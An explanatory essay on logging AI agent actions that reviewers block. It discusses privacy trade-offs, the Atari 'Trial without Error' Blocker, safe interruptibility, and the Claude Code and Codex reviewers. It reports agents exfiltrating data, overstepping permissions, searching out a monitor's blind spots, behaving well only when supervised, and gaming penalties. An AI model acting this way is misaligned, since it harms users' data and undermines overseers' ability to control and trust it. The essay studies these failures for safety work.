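# Learning from withheld agent actions without retaining the blocked content

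## What a withheld action is and what its record can keep

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools. It runs commands, edits files, sends messages or places orders on someone's behalf, often over dozens of steps. At each step the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as the file to send and the address to send it to. The software around the model carries out the call and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it when it acts more directly in the world, pursues longer-term goals and gets less human instruction about how to reach them.

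A withheld action, also called "blocked" or "denied", is one that an agent proposed and a reviewer stopped before it ran. Many agents have such a reviewer, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the reviewer was originally the user, who had to approve commands and file changes. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the constant clicking wore down their attention. A model has reviewed actions by default on several plans since 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of internal use in which 720 of 10,000 actions reached the reviewer, which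 denied 7.

A withheld action does no damage, but it shows what the agent would have done. If the action could foreseeably have caused harm, it is a near miss. If it was harmless, the reviewer made a false positive error by withholding it. Letting a harmful action through is a false negative.

A near-miss record is anything stored about a near miss, from a full transcript to a single count. Developers could use these records to improve agents and reviewers. But reviewers often stop an action because it contains sensitive content, such as a password, a patient's file, a trade secret, or instructions for making something dangerous. Storing the action in full makes another copy of that content.

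### One stopped upload at five levels of detail

In an invented case, an analyst at a wholesale firm asks an agent to share the third-quarter sales summary with the regional managers. The agent lists the shared folder, opens q3_customers.csv and mistakes it for the summary. The file contains the names, email addresses and unpaid balances of 2,140 customers. Its notes column also contains the password for the billing database, "Heron-2026", and the comment "same as last year, new year on the end". The agent writes a command that would post the whole table as text to a public site, intending to send the managers the link. The reviewer stops the command and gives a reason. The agent looks again, finds the real summary and puts it in the managers' private folder.

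Real incidents look much like this. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent trying to share a script for debugging wrote a command to post it on GitHub Gist, a site for sharing code snippets. In another entry, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster.

The firm can record the stopped upload at five levels of detail:

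1. Full transcript. The analyst's request, the folder listing, all 2,140 rows as the agent read them, the agent's reasoning ("a public link is quickest"), the command with the rows in it a second time, the reviewer's verdict and reason, and the agent's move to the private folder.
2. Redacted transcript. The same sequence with placeholders for the private values. The notes cell now reads: "billing database [PASSWORD], same as last year, new year on the end".
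3. Structured fields. A short form with fixed entries, written out below.
4. Category and severity. "Data exposure, high."
5. A count. "Withheld uploads, week 41: 3", where this upload is one of the three.

```
date:                7 October 2026
requested:           share sales summary
proposed action:     upload
data type:           customer records
credential present:  yes
destination type:    public
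destination named by user:  no
decision:            withheld
next step:           summary to private folder
```

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that developers should store complete activity logs by default, because nobody can reconstruct an incident without the model's full inputs. A complete log covers the inputs and outputs of every component: the prompts, the web pages or files the model took in, its reasoning, its actions, and the output of any filters around it. They would include only redacted logs in incident reports.

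Redaction does not remove all the information about a secret. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes software that replaces private values with placeholders before a transcript reaches a model provider. The paper acknowledges that a value's format, its last characters, the other values it appears with and the surrounding text can all reveal information. A placeholder's label also shows what kind of secret it replaced. In the firm's redacted transcript, anyone who remembers last year's password can work out the redacted one from the remark beside [PASSWORD].

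Structured fields replace the free text. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches such an entry for a single tool call. The entry links the session, the agent's plan, the call and the permission the agent used, and it stores hashes of the arguments and outputs instead of the raw content. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint computed from a text. Someone who still has the customer table can check it against the hash, but nobody can read the table from the hash alone. Short, guessable values are an exception, because an attacker can hash every likely password and compare. Hashes, labels, rules, summaries and model weights are all derived records, meaning things computed from the original event that may be kept after the original is gone.

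Somebody has to choose a record's fixed fields before knowing what questions analysts will ask. For example, *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) records each recommendation about an agent's use of resources with a coarse time, a task category, the recommendation, a flag for fallbacks, an optional quality score and some filtered metadata. An analyst can use these fields to work out how often the system made each recommendation, but not how many tokens (the units of text that models process) it saved, unless somebody also logged actual token use.

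Keeping only counts is safer still, but counts reveal very little. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, had 74 session transcripts full of personal data and extracted only the number of times the automatic checks ran and the number of shell commands they blocked. These counts show how busy a reviewer is but not whether any particular block was right.

### Where the sensitive content sits

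The most obvious place to find the blocked content is in the withheld action's arguments, since the upload command contained the whole table. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) searched 102,233 raw records from one developer's 45 sessions with a coding agent and found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 of them. Only 44 of these records were prompts the developer had typed, while 654 were the agent's own messages and 628 were tool arguments. Many of the matches are loose, so 1,326 overstates the number of real secrets. The 208 confident matches may be more informative, as they came from just 5 distinct access tokens, with about 40 copies of each on average.

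The context before the action can also contain the withheld content. The agent had read the table before it wrote the command, so the rows would be in the transcript even if the command had only named the file. When several agents share a task, their messages to one another spread the content further. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) counted a leak whenever a private field that the task did not require appeared in a channel. In its multi-agent tests, this happened in 27.2% of final outputs and 68.8% of messages between agents. The tests used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the percentages may well differ now, but checking only the final output would miss internal copies with any model.

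A leak in the reviewer's written reason is easier to overlook. "Blocked: posts customer balances and the billing password Heron-2026 to a public site" explains the block clearly, but it also leaks the password. Anthropic limited the reviewer in Claude Code to reading the user's messages and the agent's tool calls so that neither the agent's arguments nor hostile text in a file could sway the verdict. This also gives the reviewer less to quote in its reason, but it would not help the wholesale firm, whose password was in the tool call itself.

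Later summaries can bring the blocked content back. In one group of tests in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), the gateway between an agent and its tools logs every call with its arguments unredacted. When a user who is troubleshooting later asks the agent to read the log and list the recent calls, its reply repeats the logged credentials. The firm could carefully scrub its original transcript and still find "Heron-2026" in a weekly digest. Some logging standards reduce the risk by limiting what gets recorded. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that software record token counts but makes the chat history, which includes tool-call arguments, opt-in.

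### Three aims that conflict

The firm wants its record to help improve behaviour, so that the upload does not happen again. The record should also serve as an audit log, a protected record from which someone can later check what a system did and why, and it should keep no sensitive content.

Improving behaviour conflicts with keeping no content because the agent's real error came before the upload, when it mistook a customer table for a sales summary. The evidence for this is in the folder listing and the table. The structured fields emphasise "public", but an agent that learned only to avoid public sites might still send the same table, with every customer's debts and the password, to the managers' private folder. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing a failure to the agent and step that caused it, treats step-by-step inputs and outputs as essential but warns that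 they may expose private information. It avoids this problem by using traces from controlled runs on public tasks. *AgentGuard* (2026) likewise derives its protective rules from 461 traces that include tool outputs, all from test tasks with a planted difficulty. Both papers show how much a developer can do with full traces, but neither had to handle real customer data.

Suppose an auditor asks six months later whether the reviewer was right. The record has "credential present: yes", but the reviewer filled in that field, and without the original string the auditor cannot tell a password from a product code. This is why Ezell and colleagues want complete logs, though they accept that a full investigation may be impossible under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to store a customer's prompts and model responses after processing them. Missing information is also a problem in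 their case study of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories leave out the sensitive details, so outsiders cannot determine exactly why the assistant complied.

The conflict between improving behaviour and later checking is less obvious because both can use more data, but training on an agent's records can make later records less useful as evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning, such as a penalty whenever it reasons about cheating, can lead the model to hide the bad behaviour. If the firm penalised its agent for writing "a public link is quickest", the agent might stop writing that but keep using public links, leaving the next auditor with less evidence. An auditor also needs the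 reviewer's original verdict, including any mistakes, while a trainer needs the corrected one, so a firm that wants to support both uses has to store both verdicts.

No published system appears to meet all three aims. Khan and K S built a ledger that comes close on two, since it stores none of the content and exposes tampering. But they built it so that people can check an agent's work, and they do not use it to train anything. The rest of the design has to come from fields that developed separately, including privacy theory, software logging, agent guardrails and accident investigation.

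### Improving the agent or improving the reviewer

The firm could change the agent so that it stops proposing such uploads, or change the reviewer so that it catches them more reliably. To make a lasting change to the agent, a developer needs a training signal, which is information used to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The signal can be a label, a reward or a preferred alternative. Here the record includes a preferred alternative, because the agent later shared the right document in the right place. A trainer would have to present that choice together with the situation that called for it, which includes the table. The reason that a reviewer sends back can guide the agent for the rest of the session, but it doesn't change the weights.

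A reviewer can often work with less. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which an agent that has caused an incident first repairs the damage and then writes a short rule for the future. One example rule, which names no file or user, blocks any plan that "suggests copying files from system directories into user-level folders". The paper reports success rates above 90% for detecting incidents, repairing them and preventing a repeat, across three types of agent. The method starts from actions that have already run, but a withheld action could supply the same kind of rule, such as one that blocks plans to post customer records to a public site. *LiSA* (2026) also leaves the model unchanged and improves a fixed guardrail using occasional user reports.

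Improving the rules does not change the agent, which will still post the table if the reviewer is down for an hour. Withheld actions are also a biased sample for improving a reviewer. They include its false positives and the harmful actions it rightly stopped, but none of its false negatives, because those actions ran. A firm that learned only from withheld actions could reduce its reviewer's mistaken blocks but would never discover what the reviewer had missed.

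### How much of the decision survives in the record

Information theory limits what any of these records can do. Let X be the full event, R the record computed from it, S the sensitive content and Y the correct decision, allow or withhold. The entropy H(Y) measures, in bits, how uncertain the decision is before someone reads the record, and H(Y|R) measures how uncertain it remains afterward. The difference is the mutual information, I(R;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|R). The firm wants I(R;Y) to be high and I(R;S) to be low.

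Since R comes from X alone, it has nothing to add about Y for someone who already has X. In symbols, I(R;Y|X) = 0, and the chain rule for mutual information then gives

I(R;Y) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|R).

The last term is never negative, so I(R;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Y). The term equals the information about Y that the firm lost by keeping R instead of X, which no later analysis of R can recover.

*Bottleneck Problems* (Asoodeh and Calmon, 2020) builds two classic problems on this condition. The information bottleneck problem is to find the most compact summary of X that stays informative about Y. The privacy funnel problem, introduced in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues, 2014), is to preserve a set amount of information about X as a whole while leaking as little as possible about S. The problem is easier for a near-miss record, which has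 to preserve only the decision. The closest match is a formulation in *Deep Privacy Funnel Model* (2024) that limits both the summary's complexity and its leakage, and balances them against its usefulness.

A record containing only the correct verdict would score perfectly but be useless for learning, because the next upload arrives without its verdict. For learning, R has to mean the parts of the record that a reviewer will also have before deciding on the next upload.

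Suppose the firm has 100 past uploads, of which the 50 to private destinations were fine and the 50 to public ones were not. For an upload picked at random, the uncertainty about whether it was fine, H(Y), is 1 bit. A record that keeps only the destination type removes all of that uncertainty, so I(R;Y) is also 1 bit. If passwords were equally common in both groups, that record gives no information about whether an upload contained one. If the record instead kept only the time of day, I(R;Y) might be zero.

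Partial losses are more typical. Suppose the record's only field is "left the company network", which is true of all 50 public uploads and of 25 private ones that went to a partner's server. The 25 uploads that stayed inside are all harmless, but so are 25 of the 75 that left. H(Y|R) is therefore 0.75 × 0.918 ≈ 0.69 bits, and I(R;Y) is about 0.31 bits. A reviewer that learned to block everything leaving the network would stop 25 harmless uploads.

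A low leakage figure can still include the full disclosure of a secret, because mutual information is an average. Makhdoumi and colleagues prove that a small I(R;S) limits how much an attacker gains on average from seeing the record, for any bounded measure of the attacker's error. But if 100,000 records each concern a different random 40-bit password, and a fault prints one of the passwords in full, the average leakage is still only 0.0004 bits per record. Asoodeh and Calmon also note that mutual information may give no proper privacy guarantee and is hard to estimate from data.

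The hardest cases are those where the decision depends on the sensitive content itself. Suppose all 100 uploads go to a public site for reporting software faults. Fifty contain a live password and must be blocked, and fifty contain a dummy such as "changeme" and can go out. Y is now a function of the string S, so I(R;S) is at least as large as I(R;Y) for every possible record. Keeping the full bit about the decision therefore leaks at least one bit about the string. A field reading "live password: yes" leaks exactly one bit, which most firms would accept. The field is enough for an auditor's tally, but a reviewer cannot learn from it how to recognise the next live password, because that requires the strings. The firm can instead test each string against its own password store during the review and keep only the answer. No such lookup exists for hazardous instructions. To learn which chemistry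 questions are permitted and which are forbidden, a reviewer needs examples of both.

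## Atari agents whose dangerous actions a human blocked

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. Training changes the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that the agent collects more reward. Many methods do this by estimating Q(s, a), the total reward the agent should expect after taking action a in state s. These estimates come from experience, so an agent that starts with no knowledge learns that an action is disastrous only by taking it or a similar one.

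In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn without causing any catastrophes if a human blocked every dangerous action, and whether a model could then take over from the human. They used each blocked action both to penalise the agent and as a labelled example for training the model.

### Training the Blocker

The game runs slowly enough for a human to judge every frame. The agent proposes an action a in state s. The human lets acceptable actions through. If an action would be catastrophic, the human replaces it with a safe action a*, and the agent receives a penalty r* in place of the reward. Software stores the state, the proposed action and a label for whether the human blocked it.

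The researchers then trained a "Blocker" on these examples, a small image-recognition network that takes in the screen and the proposed action and scores how likely the human would be to block it. They wanted almost no false negatives, so they started with a threshold low enough to stop anything suspicious and raised it until the agent could learn the game. Once the Blocker did well on examples held back from training, the human stopped watching and the Blocker checked every action from then on.

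An Atari agent's deaths harm nobody, so the researchers had to choose which outcomes to treat as catastrophic. In Pong, the catastrophe was letting the paddle get close to the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, shooting one's own defensive barriers; and in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote that chases the player. The overseer could prevent any of these by changing the agent's action at the last moment, which took no skill at the game. Two of the authors watched for four to four and a half hours per game, and the Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

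The replacement action in Pong was always "up", and in Space Invaders it was the agent's own move without the shot. Road Runner had no fixed replacement. The agent received the penalty and had to choose again, much as a coding agent does after a denial.

### Two successes and a failure

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, the Pong and Space Invaders agents caused none and still played well. The Pong Blocker needed only 120 labelled catastrophes. It also worked on agents it had never reviewed, including one that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, oversight reduced deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000 but never eliminated them.

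For comparison, the researchers trained agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but were not blocked from causing it. Catastrophes became rare but never stopped. The cause in Pong was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network forgets what it learned earlier as it trains on new experience. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. An agent working under the Blocker still proposed a catastrophe about once every hundred episodes. When the researchers froze its weights, the rate fell to about three in a thousand, or to zero if the agent always took its top-rated action. Counting blocked attempts was enough to reveal the problem here, unlike in the earlier examples, because everybody already agreed on what a correct block was.

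In Road Runner, an agent that dies at the right moment on Level 1 gets to repeat part of the level, where it earns more points than it would on the unfamiliar Level 2. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual ways of dying. After 16 million frames, though, the agent started moving along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The Blocker presumably missed the danger because that position looked unlike the rest of the game. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Training amounted to a search for the Blocker's mistakes, since the agent explored at random and reward reinforced whatever the Blocker didn't stop. The agent could find these mistakes without understanding the Blocker.

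The method also had a labour problem. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

time = seconds per label × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong this gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. But the agent attempted a catastrophe every 166 frames only while it was incompetent. Once it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted one about every 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples would then take about 110 days. Better agents produce fewer near misses to learn from. In the Codex snapshot described earlier, with 7 denials in 10,000 actions, collecting 120 denials would take about 171,000 actions.

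The near misses can also become less varied. When the overseer penalised the Space Invaders agent for shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier and did not go under the other two for many episodes. The researchers estimated that collecting examples there would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right.

### What the agent learns depends on which action the record names

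A one-state example shows what a learner can conclude from a block. An agent at a roadside can "cross" or "wait". It currently estimates Q(cross) = 10 and Q(wait) = 0, so it proposes to cross. A reviewer stops it and makes it wait, which earns 0, and the episode ends. With no later steps to consider, the update just moves an estimate part of the way toward the reward:

Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + α r

Here α is the learning rate, say 0.5. The result depends on which action the record uses for a. The last column of the table assumes that the agent still occasionally tries crossing after it starts to prefer waiting.

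| What the record contains | Q(cross) after one block | After two | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed action: "wait, 0" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Proposed action: "cross, 0" | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Proposed action with a penalty of 5: "cross, −5" | 2.5 | −1.25 | −5 |

If the log records the executed action, the agent will still propose crossing after a thousand blocks. The entry "wait, 0" is identical to the one an agent would have left if it had chosen to wait, so no analysis of the log can recover the proposal. If the log records the proposed action without a penalty, the estimate for crossing falls toward 0 but never below the value of waiting, so the agent learns that crossing gains nothing but has no reason to stop proposing it. Only adding a penalty changes the agent's choice, which happens after two blocks. Saunders and colleagues recorded the proposed action with a penalty.

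The wholesale firm would have the same problem if it logged only executed actions. Its log would show that the agent opened a customer file and then put the right summary in the right folder. A model trained to imitate the log might learn to file the summary correctly, but its training data would not include the blocked upload.

A penalty teaches an agent how much reward it loses when an action is refused, not that the action is forbidden. If the reviewer approved crossing with probability q, the expected reward for proposing it would be 10q − 5(1 − q), which is positive whenever q is above one third. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses this arithmetic deliberately. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward for a model that suggests a programmer's next edit: 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion, −0.25 if the user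 rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. A model maximising this reward should make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. The version Cursor trained this way, with a more complicated reward, made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

A one-in-four chance of approval is high enough for code suggestions but far too low for uploading customer data. In Pong and Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues set the penalty for a catastrophe above the maximum total reward an agent could get in an episode, so that no reward could outweigh it.

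### Which learning methods ignore a block

Developers sometimes want an agent to learn nothing from an intervention. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and the operator then shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it receives no reward. These interruptions lower the average reward for going out to about 0.5, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although the operator never meant to change the task. An agent that expects to lose reward this way could also learn to disable its off switch.

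Whether that happens depends on how the method looks ahead. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods, with these updates:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions a′ available in the next state, whichever one the agent takes. Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next, so when an operator forces that action, the interruption affects the estimate.

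Suppose the agent reaches a fork before the road. One path leads to the crossing, and a side path is worth 4. If the record lists executed actions and γ is 1, Q-learning values the path to the crossing at 10, the highest estimated value of any action there, so the agent keeps returning to the crossing even though the reviewer always blocks it. Sarsa values that path at 0 because the agent ends up waiting there, so the agent takes the side path.

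Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning it converges to the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted again. Sarsa is not, but it becomes safely interruptible if its update draws a′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the forced action. The proofs require the agent to keep executing every action occasionally in every state, so the probability of interruption can approach 1 but not reach it. A reviewer that stops every crossing breaks this condition, which leaves the estimate of 10 as an untested initial guess.

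*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) generalises this. The usual model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, consists of states S, actions A, transition probabilities P_S, rewards R and a discount γ. The paper's modified-action Markov decision process adds P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. If nobody interferes, this is π(a | s). Since P_A depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a reviewer that considers what the agent would do in other situations.

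They compare four methods, including the two versions of Sarsa, which they call "empirical" and "virtual". The fourth, evolution strategies, tries out whole policies and keeps those that get the most reward.

| Method | How it judges an action | Response to a block |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Assumes the best next action | Ignores it |
| Virtual Sarsa | Draws the next action from the agent's own policy | Ignores it |
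| Empirical Sarsa | Uses the next action that was executed | Ignores a block on the current action, but has a reason to avoid states where it expects blocks |
| Evolution strategies | Compares total rewards of whole policies | Adapts fully, with a reason to avoid supervised states and to look acceptable to the reviewer |

In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and in either it can do the work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. When the agent picks the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation and, if it exploits the flaw there, forces the agent to abort with a penalty of 3. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit it, and lost 3 each time. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation,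 where nobody checked, and exploited the flaw for 1. Evolution strategies learned to behave honestly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Each method gave the same result in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt say the low-scoring agents are arguably preferable because they leave the flaw visible.

These results assume that the learner sees the executed action. Langlois and Everitt point out that if it instead sees the action before modification, Q-learning treats the intervention as part of the environment and learns to account for it. At the fork, Q(cross) would then fall to 0 or below, the path to the crossing would be worth 0, and the agent would take the side path. So the change that lets an agent learn from a block can also give it a reason to avoid the reviewer. This is harmless if the side path is a footbridge, but the agent would have the same reason to take it if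 it were another stretch of road that nobody watches.

### Whether the researchers could have deleted the frames

Saunders and colleagues kept the screen, the proposed action and the label for every frame the human reviewed. For each blocked action, they also kept the replacement action and the penalty. None of this data was sensitive, but they may not have needed all of it once the Blocker was running.

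In Pong and Space Invaders, the researchers could have deleted all the blocked content, because the Blocker stopped every catastrophe and needed no repairs. In Road Runner, they needed the content to repair an early Blocker that failed. They spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, and deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Without the frames, they would probably have had to repeat hours of oversight, because they could not have told from the labels alone which ones were wrong.

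A record containing less than the full screen might still have worked. In Pong, a reviewer probably needs only the paddle's height and the proposed move. In Road Runner, the distance and direction of the Coyote might even have worked better than the full screen, because those numbers mean the same thing everywhere on the screen, including the top corner. Saunders and colleagues didn't test this, and it would work only if someone knew in advance which facts matter.

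The Space Invaders agent learned from a replay buffer, which stored its most recent million steps. Even if the Blocker's training set had been deleted, frames from the period of human oversight would also have stayed in this buffer until newer ones replaced them.

### Language-model agents that learn from interventions

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy-gradient methods, which make well-rewarded actions more likely without keeping a table of values. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. What the developer records matters as much as the training method. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that when Cursor trained its coding agent, Composer, on live use, they originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. On a task that Composer was likely to fail, a proper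 attempt risked a penalty but a broken call did not, so training favoured broken calls. They fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. In another case, Composer avoided penalties for bad edits by asking clarifying questions instead of editing, much as the Space Invaders agent stayed away from the barriers.

*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the Atari scheme. Its agent operates a simulated power grid that starts with overloaded lines. A checker tries each proposed tool call on a copy of the simulator. If the call would overload another line or make an overloaded one noticeably worse, the checker rejects it and the agent proposes something else. Zhou and colleagues used the checker's assessments as a training reward, then removed the checker. The trained agent scored 0.844, against 0.778 for the untrained one, so it had learned something that didn't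 depend on the checker. No other reward they tested beat the untrained agent under these conditions. The detailed reward also outperformed one based only on the number of overloaded lines, which suggests that the count alone leaves out information the agent could use.

A developer can also train on the replacement action. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and the agent learns nothing. When that happens, a reviewer finds the step where an attempt went wrong, a corrector rewrites it, and the corrected run replaces one of the failures. The reviewer and corrector see the scoring criteria, which the agent must not see, so a further check rejects any rewrite that reveals them. The method beat ordinary reinforcement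 learning on five benchmarks. Unlike a penalty, it shows the agent what to do instead, but somebody has to supply the right action.

Robotics researchers have tried to relax that requirement. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that gives a negative reward when a human takes over, so the human's correction need not be especially good. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, treat each takeover as a preference for the human's action over the agent's and extend that preference to the states they predict will come next. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) draws its signal from whatever follows an action, such as a user's correction or a tool's output, and a reviewer's denial could presumably provide a signal too.

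Other researchers have built modern versions of the Blocker. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working with a web agent and trained models to predict when a person would step in. Training raised their best model's accuracy from 23.9% to 85.3% of steps, which is no better than always predicting "no intervention". On the interventions themselves, the F1 score, which penalizes both missed interventions and false alarms, rose only from 0.264 to 0.302. The training set had just 1,247 steps, about one in eight of them an intervention. Each step included a screenshot and the page's structure, which is a lot of potentially private material for a small gain. However, in a study of 16 people, users rated an agent equipped with such a model 36.8% higher.

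*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) trains a reviewer for coding agents. During training, the developers can use evidence of what happened after each proposed action, including whether the task succeeded, but the finished reviewer has to decide before the action runs. A withheld action produces no such evidence unless someone runs it in a copy of the environment, as Zhou and colleagues did with their power grid.

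## Claude Code and Codex: withheld actions in everyday coding work

Blocks are harder to judge in coding work than in Atari games, because the same command can be what one user wanted and a serious overstep for another. Anthropic added an automatic reviewer, auto mode, to Claude Code on 24 March 2026 (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). OpenAI released Auto-review, the reviewer in Codex, about a month later.

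Anthropic tuned auto mode mainly for honest mistakes and for overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the user's goal but takes steps the user would not have approved. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user asks for a tidy-up and three out of four coding agents delete .env.old, an old settings file. These agents were capable of doing the tidy-up but did not have permission to delete that file.

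### From a proposed action to a safer one

Most of what Claude Code does never reaches the reviewer. The agent can generally read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, and the user's fixed rules settle some other actions. The reviewer judges the rest, mainly shell commands and network requests. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls apart from simple lookups, and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions. Before running a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code also checks whether any exists and tells the reviewer.

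The reviewer works in up to two passes. In the first, fast pass, it is told to lean toward blocking and answers yes or no without reasoning. If it flags the action, it reads the same material again and reasons before deciding. Its rules are written in ordinary English, and Anthropic sorts them by whether a user can override them. Some rules, including the built-in rule against sending data to outsiders, block an action whatever the user says. Others allow the action if a listed exception applies or the user's request specifically describes it. For example, "clean up the repo" is too vague to authorise a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" is specific enough.

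If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives the reason in place of the tool's result. In most sessions the reason is only the name of a rule, such as "[Data Exfiltration]". The agent also gets an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. Originally, the run ended at that point if no user was present, but in current versions the agent keeps working without the blocked action.

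Codex runs its agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Routine actions inside the sandbox need no review, but the agent needs approval from a second Codex agent to act outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that sees the user's messages and the tool calls, as Anthropic's does, plus the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results. The reviewer returns a written rationale, and after a denial the agent must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn.

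Both products let the user have a denied action retried. Claude Code lists denied actions and lets the user mark one for a retry. Codex keeps up to 10 recent denials per conversation. The user's approval in Codex covers one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer examines the action again and may still refuse it.

In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. In another, a user wanted read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The agent often recovers without help. Of the 7 denials in the Codex snapshot by Trębacz and colleagues, 4 led to a safer alternative and 3 to a question for the user.

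### What lasts beyond the session

A denial doesn't change the agent's weights, so a new session starts with no memory of it. Within a session, the reviewer enforces a user's instruction, such as "don't push", by rereading the conversation at each check. When the conversation gets long, Claude Code compresses it, and the instruction may be lost.

A reason that is only a rule's name, such as "[Data Exfiltration]", cannot repeat the billing password, which solves one problem from the wholesale firm's case. But it also leaves out the fact that the agent opened the wrong file.

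A more detailed reason for a block can guide the agent better. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests a reviewer that receives a report of a command's effects from a trial run in a sandbox. In one case, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a supplied tool. Auto mode allowed the command, and the tool overwrote the project's source code. The reviewer with the report saw the overwrite and blocked the command, and the agent, given the reason, copied the files itself. In another case, a database update would also have deleted three tables. After the block, the agent backed up the database and ran only the part the user needed. The typical report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw trace, so the useful information from a near miss can be small. It can still be sensitive, because a report on a changed file may quote the file.

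After several blocks, Claude Code may also offer to draft a description of the user's environment for later sessions, listing the storage, websites and code repositories the reviewer should trust. To write the draft, Claude Code reads the project's settings and the names of hosts, storage buckets and commands from recent sessions, but never the user's messages. The user accepts or discards the draft as a whole. The result is a derived record of a few lines in plain English. OpenAI suggests a less structured version, in which the user asks Codex to analyse old transcripts before changing the reviewer's policy.

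Both products keep the blocked content on the user's computer. Claude Code stores session transcripts there as plain text for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, and Codex also saves its reviewer's transcripts locally. A company that wants a central record can set up a small program, called a hook, to run when Claude Code denies an action. The hook receives the action's exact input, and the company could set it to save everything or only the date and the rule's name.

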